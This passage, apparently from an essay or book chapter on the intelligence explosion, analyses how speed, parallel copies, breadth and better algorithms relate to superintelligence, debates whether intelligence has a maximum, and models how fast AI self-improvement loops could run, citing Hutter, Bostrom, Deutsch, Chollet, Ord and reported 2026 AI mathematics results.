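The poodle example doesn't refute Vinge, because the insight comes from the program and none of the dogs has it. But it does show that a slow, simple mind isn't a barrier if it can follow the right instructions. A human can follow instructions deliberately, with scrap paper and patience, and can also look for better ones.

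This is why the dog is a poor guide to what a fast human mind could do. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions brain emulation as a reply to Walsh, since a simulated human would start out with language and an education. History also suggests that extra thinking time helps people more than it would help dogs. Human brains have changed little in tens of thousands of years, yet people have gone from stone tools to computers because they could write down what they learned and build on it. They could also experiment on the world around them, which a fast mind in a sealed computer could not do.

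AI developers also use faster computers to train new programs, not just to run old ones faster. Walsh himself says that neural networks improved largely because researchers trained bigger ones on more data, which required more processing power. This produced different networks, so the change was more like rewiring Vinge's dog than speeding it up.

### Hutter's view from inside and outside

Hutter asks what a speed explosion would look like to the minds taking part in it. He imagines a society of software minds in a simulated world, and considers what happens when the computer gets faster:

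| What the extra computing power speeds up or adds | From the inside | From the outside |
|---|---|---|
| The minds and their world together | Nothing changes, except that the real world seems slower | The same events happen faster |
| Only the minds | More thought about each observation, but less new information per thought | Better decisions in a given time |
| Only their surroundings | More information per thought, but less thought about each event | Better-informed decisions in a given time |
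| More minds at the same speed | No individual thinks any better | The society may invent more each year |

The lack of information matters more in some activities than in others. A chess player with a million times as long to think about each move needs no more information, because the whole position is on the board. But a doctor who thinks a million times faster and waits a day for a blood test would experience that day as more than 2,700 years. If a colleague took ten seconds to answer a question, the wait would be almost four months for her. Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do by thinking longer about limited information.

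People outside the simulated society would soon lose track of it. They could record it and watch in slow motion, but if it ran a million times faster than the outside world, a recording of one outside day would take them over 2,700 years to watch. Hutter adds that the society would have good reasons to compress its information by replacing repeated patterns with shorter codes. Perfectly compressed information has no patterns, so it looks like random noise. Outsiders might see a strange physical process and not recognise it as thought.

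Hutter therefore asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither insiders nor outsiders experience one. Under Chalmers's stipulation, the answer is no when everything speeds up together, because each mind does the same things as before. In other cases, an explosion could have happened without anyone noticing, much as a compressed novel is still a novel to someone who has the program to unpack it. Outsiders could also test for an explosion by giving the society a problem whose answer is hard to find but easy to verify. Hutter allows that the fast minds could, at least for a while, send information at a rate people could absorb.

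Chalmers thinks both groups would probably notice more than Hutter suggests. Insiders could compare themselves with processes that had not sped up, and better algorithms would noticeably change how they thought. Outsiders would feel the effects on their own world.

The slow-motion recording suggests a way to tell speed from intelligence. If people could follow everything in it, the minds were only faster, but if people couldn't follow it at any playback speed, something else might have changed. The test is imperfect, because most people couldn't follow a recording of a mathematics seminar either, though some of them could with enough study.

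### What a millionfold speed-up buys

At a million times the normal speed, a year of thought takes about 32 seconds. Chen (2023), in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, quotes Bostrom's calculation that such a mind could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. What it could achieve in that time depends on how quickly the effort grows as problems get larger:

| Task | How the effort grows | What a millionfold speed-up adds |
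|---|---|---|
| Reading a text | In proportion to its length | A text a million times as long |
| Comparing every pair of items in a list | With the square of the list's length | A list 1,000 times as long |
| Searching every line of play in chess | About 35-fold with each half-move (a move by one player) | About 4 half-moves |
| Trying every possible key to a code | Twofold with each binary digit | 20 binary digits |

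The last two gains are small because 35⁴ is about 1.5 million and 2²⁰ is just over a million. If a machine needed two weeks to try every key with 60 binary digits, the faster machine could try every key with 80 digits in the same time. Trying every key with 128 digits, a common length, would still take the faster machine about 11 trillion years.

A better method can help as much as all this speed. A plain search that looks eight half-moves ahead in chess has to examine about 2.3 trillion final positions. A method called alpha-beta pruning chooses an equally good move while skipping lines of play that cannot affect the choice. In the best case, it examines only about 3 million positions, about 750,000 times fewer.

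Alpha-beta pruning also makes it hard to separate speed from intelligence. Hutter asks whether, of two programs that always give the same output, the faster one is more intelligent. Chalmers suggested distinguishing faster hardware from better algorithms, and pruning is clearly a better algorithm. But it only produces the same answer sooner, which by his original stipulation is not a gain in intelligence. An early transhumanist *FAQ* distinguishes "weak" from "strong" superintelligence much as Vinge did, but acknowledges that the line between them may not be clear-cut.

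The boundary matters less when the speed-up is huge. Chalmers gives the example of a being that did the work of the Manhattan Project in one second. It would have to be the equivalent of hundreds of geniuses working about 158 million times faster. He thinks it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. That seems right about what it could get done. But we could understand its results if it explained them, whereas a dog could not understand an explanation of an atomic bomb.

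### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms, and Chen quotes his definitions:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects, whose overall performance in many very general fields is far beyond that of any current cognitive system.
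- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

The third definition largely repeats the word it is meant to explain, and people disagree about whether it describes anything separate from the other two. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, compares the three forms to the ways a baker could improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

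According to the guide, Bostrom thinks that each form of superintelligence is suited to different tasks but that any of them could eventually build the others. Fast minds could spend their extra time designing better minds, for example. This is plausible if the fast minds start at a human level. A dog that thought faster would still never design anything, so the claim depends on the minds already being good enough to make progress.

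### Dividing a problem among copies

A mind that runs a thousand times as fast as another can do the work of a thousand copies of the slower one by taking each copy's part in turn, if it has enough memory. The copies can't always do the fast mind's work. The reading guide draws the same conclusion and gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would be only a little faster than one.

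Copies do best on problems like searching for a key, where each copy can search its own range of numbers without waiting for the others. A million copies could find a key 20 binary digits longer in the same time, which is the same gain as from a millionfold speed-up. Bostrom says that collective intelligence is best at problems that divide into parts that members can solve at the same time and check separately. Testing a million possible drug molecules by computer is one such problem.

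Other problems have steps that depend on one another. In a weather simulation, each copy can take a different region, but none can start on Thursday until the copies working on neighbouring regions have finished Wednesday. If a tenth of a job consists of steps that must be done one after another, even a million copies can't finish it more than ten times as fast as one. Adding copies increases the total number of operations done per second, but it doesn't necessarily make a long chain of reasoning finish sooner. Wilks (2019), who doubts that speed as such makes a program more intelligent, writes that enough parallel processing can always increase raw speed, but this is true only of the total number of operations.

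Machines also have an advantage when steps must be done in sequence. A neuron takes several milliseconds to respond, so a judgement that a person makes in half a second can involve only about a hundred sequential steps. Yampolskiy lists greater "serial depth" among the advantages that AI systems would have over human programmers.

His list also includes instant copying, shared memories and skills, and expert knowledge of every science. A new copy of an AI system starts with everything the original knew, and it can learn what the other copies learn without the meetings and reports that people need.

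#### Knowing many fields at once

One mind that knows many fields can notice connections that separate specialists miss. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson found papers reporting that fish oil makes blood less thick. He also found papers reporting that people with Raynaud's disease, which cuts off circulation to the fingers, often have unusually thick blood. Hardly anyone had read both sets of papers. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later suggested that it helped some patients.

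The number of possible connections between fields grows much faster than the number of fields. Someone who knows two fields can compare one pair, but a machine that knows a hundred can compare 4,950. A hundred specialists know just as much between them, but each would have to guess which of the others to ask. Comparing most of the pairs would probably reveal nothing useful, so the machine would still need good judgement or a great deal of time.

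#### Whether larger groups are wiser

Hutter accepts that ant colonies and beehives seem more intelligent than single ants and bees, and that a larger society may invent more. But he sees no clear correlation between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the result is. A simple calculation shows why there might not be one. Suppose that the members of a group vote on a yes-or-no question, and that each has the same chance of being right:

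| Members | Chance that one member is right | Chance that a majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 98% |
| Independent | 40% | 2% |
| Identical copies that all make the same mistakes | 60% | 60% |

Bostrom's poodles could vote usefully because they didn't all get bored at the same moment. Copies of one AI system may all make the same mistakes, in which case a vote among them adds little. Dividing up the work can still help, since each copy can try a different approach and only one needs to succeed, as long as there is a way to recognise the success.

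Science may be an example of a group that has grown without producing proportionately more. In a comment on the reading guide, Phil Goetz reports that he counted important advances in four lists and found that the number per scientist fell between 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold from 1800 to 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about the same factor, so the total hardly changed. He blames poor organisation, because no one can read more than a tiny fraction of what others publish.

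Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, thought the easy discoveries had run out. The first experiments needed little more than a few wires, but later ones required researchers to stack several perfect layers and then destroy the surface underneath. Goetz's figures also seem to imply that science would progress as fast today with only as many scientists as in the 1700s, which the commenter doubted.

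Lists of famous advances are a crude measure, and both explanations fit them, but the two explanations lead to different predictions about AI. If the main problem is that scientists can't keep up with one another's work, AI copies that share a memory could largely avoid it. If the remaining discoveries are harder, the copies would face the same difficulty as people.

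## Whether there is anything beyond speed, memory and breadth, and whether there is a maximum

If two minds have the same speed, memory, number of copies and data, and one still does better, it has a higher quality of intelligence. Bostrom's third form of superintelligence would need this higher quality. Some people think humans already have the highest possible quality, so machines could surpass us only by having more speed, memory, copies or data.

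### The case that nothing lies beyond

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", meaning that they can create explanations of any kind. Early calculating machines each did one kind of job. Once engineers had built a computer that could run any program, later ones improved only in speed and memory, so an old one could do the same computations with enough time and storage. Deutsch thinks our ancestors crossed a similar threshold when they became universal explainers. In his view, a machine might have an idea that would take us too long to reach or need more memory than we have, but we could make up for both by using computers. He thinks that anyone who believes in ideas we could never grasp, however much help we had, is claiming that part of the world is inexplicable, which he considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

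A related argument is that the reasons people give for expecting superintelligence all describe better equipment, not a new kind of ability. Chips switch about ten million times as often as neurons fire, and AI systems don't get tired and can share what they learn immediately. On this view, these advantages let AI do more of what people already do, just as a crane lifts more than a person can.

An argument that minds can improve only by getting faster or larger requires a complete list of the things that minds do. One version lists eight ways of dealing with limited resources, missing information and conflicting demands, and concludes that a mind which had perfected all eight could only get faster or larger. Its main defence against the objection that there might be a ninth is that nobody can describe one. But we couldn't describe a way of thinking that humans can't conceive of, so this is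 hardly evidence that there isn't one.

People who hold this view also argue that we shouldn't call a machine's answer intelligent if the machine couldn't explain it to us even in principle. Experts can explain their work to any motivated learner who has enough time, they say, and a superintelligence should be able to do the same. This test seems too strict. If a machine designed a drug and the patients recovered, we would give the machine credit even if nobody could follow its reasoning. The test also covers only whether we can understand an answer, and many mathematicians can understand proofs they could never have found.

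Failing to understand something doesn't imply anything supernatural. Computers have worked out the best play in every chess position with seven pieces or fewer. In one of these positions, one side can force checkmate in 549 moves, but strong players see no plan in most of those moves. There may be no explanation much shorter than the calculation. In that case, a more intelligent player would have to look up the moves too.

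### Following a method and finding one

Hutter points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs but not faster, and that the same is true of dogs compared with worms, even if nobody can say exactly what the difference is. He knows of no good argument that humans are near the top of the scale of intelligence, even among possible biological minds. He extrapolates that machines could plausibly be much more intelligent than we are.

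Deutsch can accept the examples. In his view, humans are universal explainers, dogs are not, and there is no further threshold. The progression from worms to dogs to humans doesn't prove that another step exists, just as the progression from the abacus to the calculator to the computer doesn't prove that something can compute more than a computer can. So the disagreement is about whether humans can explain everything that can be explained.

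The comparison with computers doesn't show that a person could understand anything given enough time and memory. A universal computer can run any program, but someone has to write the program first. A person with a pencil and paper can also carry out any computation, including that of a machine far more intelligent than the person. For example, a language model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each token it writes. Someone who did one of these per second would need more than 6,000 years per token. After working through every token, the person would have the model's answer but might not understand any of it. The philosopher John Searle described a similar case in 1980, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Searle used the case to argue that computers don't understand anything, but one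 can accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese without accepting that conclusion.

Deutsch knows that running programs is not the same as creating explanations, since for decades computers could run any program but explained nothing. His claim about people therefore needs separate support. The best support is that people have explained things our ancestors never had to deal with, such as what happens inside stars. But this can't show that people can explain everything, because we wouldn't notice the explanations we can't think of.

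With unlimited time, anyone who can check a proof line by line could find any proof that exists, by writing out all possible strings of symbols in order of length and checking each one. This would take far longer than the age of the universe, since 30 symbols can form about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ strings of 1,000 characters, but in principle a schoolchild could prove anything that the best mathematician could. So if differences in the time needed don't count as differences in intelligence, no human is more intelligent than any other.

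### A gap of a billion years

If people could match a machine's ideas only after a billion years, one could call the difference one of degree, because more time would close the gap, or one of kind, because nobody has a billion years. A more useful test is whether a single increase in speed would close the gap on every problem. It would if one mind always took a thousand times as long as the other, since that mind is only slower, but no fixed increase is enough if the ratio keeps growing as problems get harder.

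Alpha-beta pruning, the method that lets a chess program skip lines of play that can't affect its choice, gives an advantage that keeps growing:

| Half-moves ahead | Final positions in a plain search | Final positions with pruning, in the best case | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 | 613 times |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 million | 750,000 times |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.7 billion | 919 million times |

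A computer that examines a million positions per second could look 12 half-moves ahead in about an hour with pruning, but would need 107,000 years without it.

So better methods, as well as speed and memory, make one mind better than another. Two people with equally fast brains can differ in their methods, and one can often teach the other. Whether machines could use methods that people could never learn is a harder question.

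Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, thinks they already do. People can write down 500 facts in a notebook, but their working memory is small, so they still have to think about the facts a few at a time. Towell says they will miss any pattern that doesn't show up in a small group of facts. His main example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on how its parts, of which there can be thousands, affect one another, and people had tried to predict it for decades.

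A simple case shows that this isn't always true. Suppose a lamp is on whenever an odd number of 500 switches are on. Knowing the positions of any 499 switches doesn't help you guess whether the lamp is on. Yet anyone who knows the rule can go down a list of all 500 and keep track of whether the number switched on is odd or even. But people can't use a pattern that involves hundreds of things at once and has no short rule. Protein folding may be full of such patterns. If so, Towell would say that AlphaFold thinks in a way that we can't, while Deutsch could say that it has a larger working memory.

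An intelligence explosion requires machines to keep finding much better methods than their makers had, though people might be able to learn those methods afterwards. It doesn't require us to settle whether intelligence involves anything beyond speed, memory and breadth, or whether it has a maximum.

### The new mathematics of 2026

AI systems solved hundreds of open mathematical problems in the autumn of 2026. Some of these results needed an enormous search, while others seem to contain new ideas.

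#### Elliptic curves

The search for elliptic curves of high rank depends mostly on scale. Elliptic curves are equations of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its solutions in fractions, apart from a finite number. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. The mathematician Noam Elkies found one of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29 in 2024. In *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank*, Epoch AI set the challenge of reaching 30, hoping that an AI would need "a useful new idea" to do it. In August 2026, Claude reached 30 and then 31, working with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Ava Howell, an engineer. The record is now at least 32.

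According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, all the new curves came from the technique that Elkies introduced in 2006, which involves slicing a certain surface in the right way. One of the searchers, Samuel Li, estimates that he and others have tried about 10¹⁹ curves. At a million curves per second, a single computer would need more than 300,000 years to do that. Li also found several new surfaces that work as well as the one Elkies used, but this extends the old method. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, sees no hint that any person or computer knows a general way to reach higher ranks.

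This doesn't show that AI can't have such an idea. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, so there may be no general method to find. There is also less reason to look for a new technique while an old one keeps breaking records.

#### The Unique Games Conjecture

The Unique Games Conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is practically impossible to find even slightly better approximate solutions than the standard methods give. Proofs in this field often use error-correcting codes, which are ways of writing out an answer with so much repetition that a few random checks will probably reveal if it is false. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the proof uses "a completely new bizarre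 code", built by "some crazy recursive construction", and that specialists would have expected one of two other codes.

So a machine can find something that experts in a field had not thought of. But people were inventing new codes too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes how three researchers hurried to publish their own result before the AI proof came out. They had used a new code to prove a weaker statement, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). One of them, Dor Minzer of MIT, had worked on related problems for seven years.

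Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and used an average of three hours of computing for each solution it found. The comparison with seven years suggests a huge advantage in speed, but it doesn't show how the model found its code. The model may have identified early on the kind of code that would work, or it may have tried many that didn't. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code, and a mathematician with better judgement might have found that proof first.

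#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. The mathematician Terence Tao said in a March 2026 interview, quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that a proof would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate fields. Claude, working with Alpöge, proved the hypothesis in November.

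If the proof depends on a new connection, breadth could explain much of the achievement, because a model with knowledge of every field is well placed to connect two of them. A new type of mathematics would be better evidence of quality. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* quotes two Oxford mathematicians. Jonathan Keating said OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version combined many things that people had already "toyed with", perhaps without the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. At first glance, he thought the new proof used "completely different ingredients". James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of the new proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques.

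This proof is also a good example for judging the test of whether a machine can explain its answers. It came as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Kevin Buzzard, who helped to verify it, told the newspaper that mathematicians knew it was correct but "just don't know what the proof is". In the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said much the same about his own understanding. Under the explainability test, the proof would not count as intelligent until someone understood it, which seems wrong.

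But much of the difficulty came from how Claude had written the proof. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that five days later, researchers at Anthropic used Claude to produce a 76,000-line version, over 200 times shorter. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has also written an unfinished 265-page account of the ideas for human readers. Moshkovitz also found the paper on the Unique Games proof impossible to read without AI help, but Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, writes that his colleague Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version and got one.

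If mathematicians come to understand these proofs fully, that will support Deutsch's claim that people can understand whatever a machine discovers, but it won't show that people would have made the discoveries themselves. Researchers could test whether newer models have better methods or only more computation by giving an older model far more time on the same problems. If it eventually found the same proofs, the newer model would be mainly faster, but if it made no progress however long it ran, the newer model would have an ability that extra time can't provide.

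### Games with a perfect player

If one mind is better than another because it uses better methods, there may be a best method. Noughts and crosses has one, and a program can learn it by playing against itself. Hutter notes that in a world consisting only of this game, computers could get faster forever without any intelligence explosion.

Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every line of play to the end of the game and choose accordingly. No existing computer could carry it out. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. He also thinks it is easy to design games for which the universe certainly contains too little matter, which would mean that intelligence in those games has a maximum no machine will ever reach.

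Universal intelligence has a maximum too, the score of Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations, rules out those that don't fit what it has observed so far, and gives more weight to the shorter ones that remain. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real machine can do all this, but real machines could get closer and closer to AIXI's score.

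Hutter says that at face value, this maximum makes an intelligence explosion impossible. But a maximum far above human intelligence would leave plenty of room for one. He doubts that people are already close to the best possible at achieving their goals, but he can't rule it out, partly because some behaviour that seemed irrational makes sense once we know the person's goals.

Go gives some evidence that humans are not close to the maximum. People had studied the game for more than two thousand years, and AlphaGo Zero became far better than any of them in three days. It would be surprising if we were close to the maximum in science or politics, which are much more complicated, when we were so far from it in a game we had studied carefully. Still, no one has found a way to measure the distance in those fields.

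### Chollet's round ball

François Chollet, as Towell reads him, suggests that people are already close to the maximum. In a later post that Towell quotes, Chollet says intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio is between the experience a mind gets and the ability it gains from it, as in his definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. He thinks improving intelligence is therefore more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, as people usually imagine it. Once the ball is nearly round, further improvements hardly matter. If people are near that point, machines would have the advantage mainly in speed, memory and recall, which Chollet thinks people can mostly get from external tools.

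A guessing game shows how efficiency can have a maximum. Someone picks a number from 1 to 1,024 at random, and you have to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. If you ask about one number at a time, you will need about 512 questions on average. If each question rules out half of the remaining numbers, you will need exactly 10. The second method is about 50 times as efficient, and no method can do better than 10 on average. Someone who needed 12 questions would already be close to that limit.

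Chollet is probably right that learning has limits of this kind, but we can't infer from that how close people are to them. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games from his own foundation, GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many moves as the median human, so the median human used at least about twice as many moves as necessary. Chollet could reply that a factor of two is the kind of marginal improvement he had in mind, and that the model had much more practice before it saw the games.

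Towell's main objection uses the no-free-lunch theorem. A way of learning can be optimal only for a particular range of problems, and evolution fitted human learning to the problems our ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a few companions or making a tool in a few steps. Human learning may therefore be close to optimal for those problems and far from optimal for others. Chollet should find this objection hard to dismiss, because he relied on the same theorem in his 2017 essay.

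AlphaFold is a weaker objection to Chollet than Towell thinks. It learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that people had worked out in laboratories, so its conversion ratio may be quite poor. It shows that a system with no better ratio than ours can succeed where people failed if it can take in far more experience. So even if Chollet is right about the optimum, machines could become far more capable than us, but a long series of self-improving machines could not keep raising their intelligence as he defines it.

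### Kinds of ceiling

A series of self-improving machines might also stop long before it reached the limits of intelligence itself. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling, and they differ a good deal in what it would take to get past them:

| Ceiling | Why progress stops there | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner is not all-knowing or all-powerful | Nothing |
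| Intelligence for given resources | The machines have the best possible design, but the solar system has only one star | Expansion to other stars, which is slow |
| Type of hardware | Even the best silicon chip may be far below what physics allows | A different kind of computer |
| Type of algorithm | Even the best neural network may waste much of the computation | A different kind of algorithm |
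| Training data | The data leave out many things, especially what people can't easily put into words | Experiments and experience |
| The starting system | The first machines in the series have some flaw that they can't fix | A new start with a different design |

The first ceiling is lower than the word "superintelligence" may suggest. In Connect Four, the player who goes first can always force a win, so even a perfect player who goes second will lose to anyone who has memorised the right moves. A perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world, and it couldn't predict a chaotic system far ahead.

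Ord adds that even unlimited computing power might not get current AI past the limit of what its type of algorithm can do. Performance may level off on tasks where a computer can't check the answers.

Ord warns that an intelligence explosion could hit one of the other ceilings before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself. The final machines therefore might not be perfectly rational, although people sometimes imagine that they would be. If the starting system sets the ceiling, explosions that began with different AI systems could end at quite different levels, though the machines might still be far more intelligent than humans in both cases.

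### Small differences near the top

A low ceiling on a score doesn't necessarily mean a low ceiling on what machines can do. Suppose one AI system makes the wrong decision 1% of the time and its successor 0.01% of the time. In a plan with 10,000 steps, the first will make about 100 mistakes and the second about one.

How much this matters depends on whether anyone can catch the mistakes. If a proof checker tests each of the 10,000 steps and the system tries again after each failure, the first system needs about 10,101 attempts and the second about 10,001, which is only about 1% fewer. Near-perfect judgement would be much more useful in a long negotiation or a military campaign, where nobody can test each decision in advance or take it back.

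## How fast a loop of speed and efficiency gains could run

Suppose that machines never find better ways of thinking, and each generation only works faster than the last or does the same work with less computation. The loop could still run quickly. The speed explosion that Ray Solomonoff described in 1985 is the simplest case, and Ord explains it with round numbers. Computers double in speed every two years because engineers keep improving the chips. At some point, AI systems that run on those chips take over the engineers' work. Once they have doubled the chips' speed, they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them only one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

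| Doubling | Time it takes | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 times the original |
| 2nd | 1 year | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 8 times |
| 10th | 34 hours | 1,024 times |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 1,048,576 times |

The sum of these times never reaches four years, however many are added, so the speed would pass every finite level before then. But the AI engineers would have only two minutes to design, manufacture and install a new chip for the 20th doubling. The loop assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought and that only thought takes time.

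### Crowding and harder ideas

Recent models mostly apply the loop to software, and they allow for research getting harder. They borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain technological progress:

rate at which A rises = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In the AI version, the symbols have these meanings:

- A is efficiency, the amount of work that AI systems do with a given amount of computation.
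- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) allows for crowding. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.8, they make progress only 1.74 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work or spend time coordinating.
- β (beta) shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0, a team of fixed size improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If it is 1, the team's percentage gains halve each time efficiency doubles.

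With a fixed number of human researchers and any β above 0, percentage growth keeps slowing down. The loop changes this because the AI systems are themselves the researchers. If C is the available computation, then L = C × A, so software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into the equation gives:

rate at which A rises = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

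If the number of chips stays the same, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). The result therefore depends on whether λ or β is larger. If λ is larger, the growing workforce more than makes up for the harder ideas, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If β is larger, each doubling takes more time. If they are equal, efficiency grows exponentially. Here are two examples with λ = 0.8, in which the first doubling takes a year:

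| | β = 0.4 | β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Power of A in the equation | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 2nd doubling | 9 months | 14 months |
| 3rd doubling | 7 months | 16 months |
| 10th doubling | 1 month | 3.5 years |
| First ten doublings together | 3.9 years | 20 years |
| All later doublings together | 3 months | No limit |

In both columns, AI does all the research and efficiency rises a thousandfold over the first ten doublings. Growth is singular in the left column, but in the right column the percentage growth rate keeps falling. Replacing every human researcher with AI is therefore not enough for an explosion. It still helps even when β is 0.4, because a human team of constant size would take twelve times as long for its tenth doubling as for its first.

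An equation of this kind has fitted real growth before. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the growth rate of the world's population was roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, which could support more people. Projected forward, that curve also reaches infinity on a particular date. But population growth has been slowing since the 1960s because richer families chose to have fewer children, which the equation didn't account for.

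Since A stands for efficiency, these models describe a labour explosion in Ord's sense. After ten doublings, the same chips could run about a thousand times as many AI researchers, but the researchers would be no better. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since they could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would if that helped more. That seems right, provided that AI can do all the research. Ord adds that there is still no model of the intelligence explosion itself.

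### The time each round takes

The equation assumes that researchers can use every gain in efficiency immediately, but a company has to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this to a microphone near a loudspeaker. The sound has to travel back to the microphone before the speaker can amplify it again, so the noise rises in steps, even though it seems to rise smoothly. Each step takes about a tenth of a second at a distance of 30 metres, whereas a step in AI research can take months or years.

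Ord calls the length of each step the generation time. He proves that growth is singular exactly when two conditions both hold:

1. The generation times get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
2. The gains add up without limit.

If only finitely many rounds of improvement fit in before a certain date, and each adds a finite amount, the total on that date is finite. If infinitely many rounds fit in and their gains add up without limit, the total passes every level before that date.

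Making each round shorter than the last is not enough to meet the first condition. Suppose that the first round takes a year and that the *n*th generation of machines works *n* times as fast as the first. The rounds then take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. A thousand rounds take 7.5 years, a million take 14.4, and the total has no limit. If the *n*th generation works *n*² times as fast, the rounds take 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and even infinitely many rounds take less than 20 months. In his own version of Solomonoff's loop, the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed this difference long before Ord did.

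Larger gains per round cannot make growth singular if generation times shrink too slowly. Suppose that every round takes six months, that the first doubles efficiency, and that each later multiplier is the square of the one before (4, 16, 256 and so on). After five years, efficiency has risen by a factor with 308 digits. No real machine could improve that much, but the growth still isn't singular, because only ten rounds have taken place.

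Singular growth is impossible if there is a minimum generation time, and Ord thinks there almost certainly is one. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting its own scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), but a system that did only this would soon run out of improvements. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

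A minimum still leaves room for extremely fast growth. Suppose that every generation doubles efficiency. The first takes 12 months, and the following ones take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, after which no generation can take less than a month:

| End of year | Efficiency compared with the start | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2-fold |
| 2 | 32 times | 16-fold |
| 3 | 131,072 times | 4,096-fold |
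| 4 | 537 million times | 4,096-fold |

Growth speeds up for the first few years, which an observer might mistake for the start of singular growth. It then settles into an exponential much faster than the original. Ord finds this sequence quite plausible, followed by a slowdown as efficiency nears a ceiling. He also warns that a rising growth rate does not show that growth is singular. If efficiency rose by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than any exponential but would not reach infinity on any date.

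Ray Kurzweil, probably the best-known popular writer on the singularity, didn't expect singular growth either. He preferred an equation in which A rises in proportion to A × log(A). It would apply, for example, if each AI researcher became a little more productive as the number of colleagues grew. A also grows faster than any exponential under this equation, but it never reaches infinity. Kurzweil thought it was hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

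### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad has three main reasons to doubt that growth would stay fast for long. The first is that good ideas get harder to find. He cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

That is a large increase, but chip density doubled about twenty times in the period, so each doubling took only about 15% more researchers than the one before. This slowed progress because the number of human researchers doesn't double each time chip density does, whereas the amount of AI labour in Solomonoff's loop does. If each doubling takes 15% more work but the engineers do it twice as fast, the doublings take 2 years, 1.15 years, 8 months, 4.6 months and so on, which adds up to 4.7 years instead of 4.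 In the growth equation, these figures correspond to a β of about 0.2 if there is no crowding. So in the best-known example of research getting harder, the difficulty grew too slowly to stop the loop.

Thorstad could answer that chips are an exception. Bloom and colleagues found that ideas got harder to find much more quickly in farming and in the economy as a whole, where β is about 3. If AI research followed that pattern, AI labour would run into diminishing returns almost immediately. The loop therefore depends on whether AI software is more like chips or farming. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) reviewed estimates of past software progress and concluded that the feedback could well be stronger than the diminishing returns, which means that λ would be greater than β. Such estimates are uncertain, partly because AI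 companies hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell which produced the progress.

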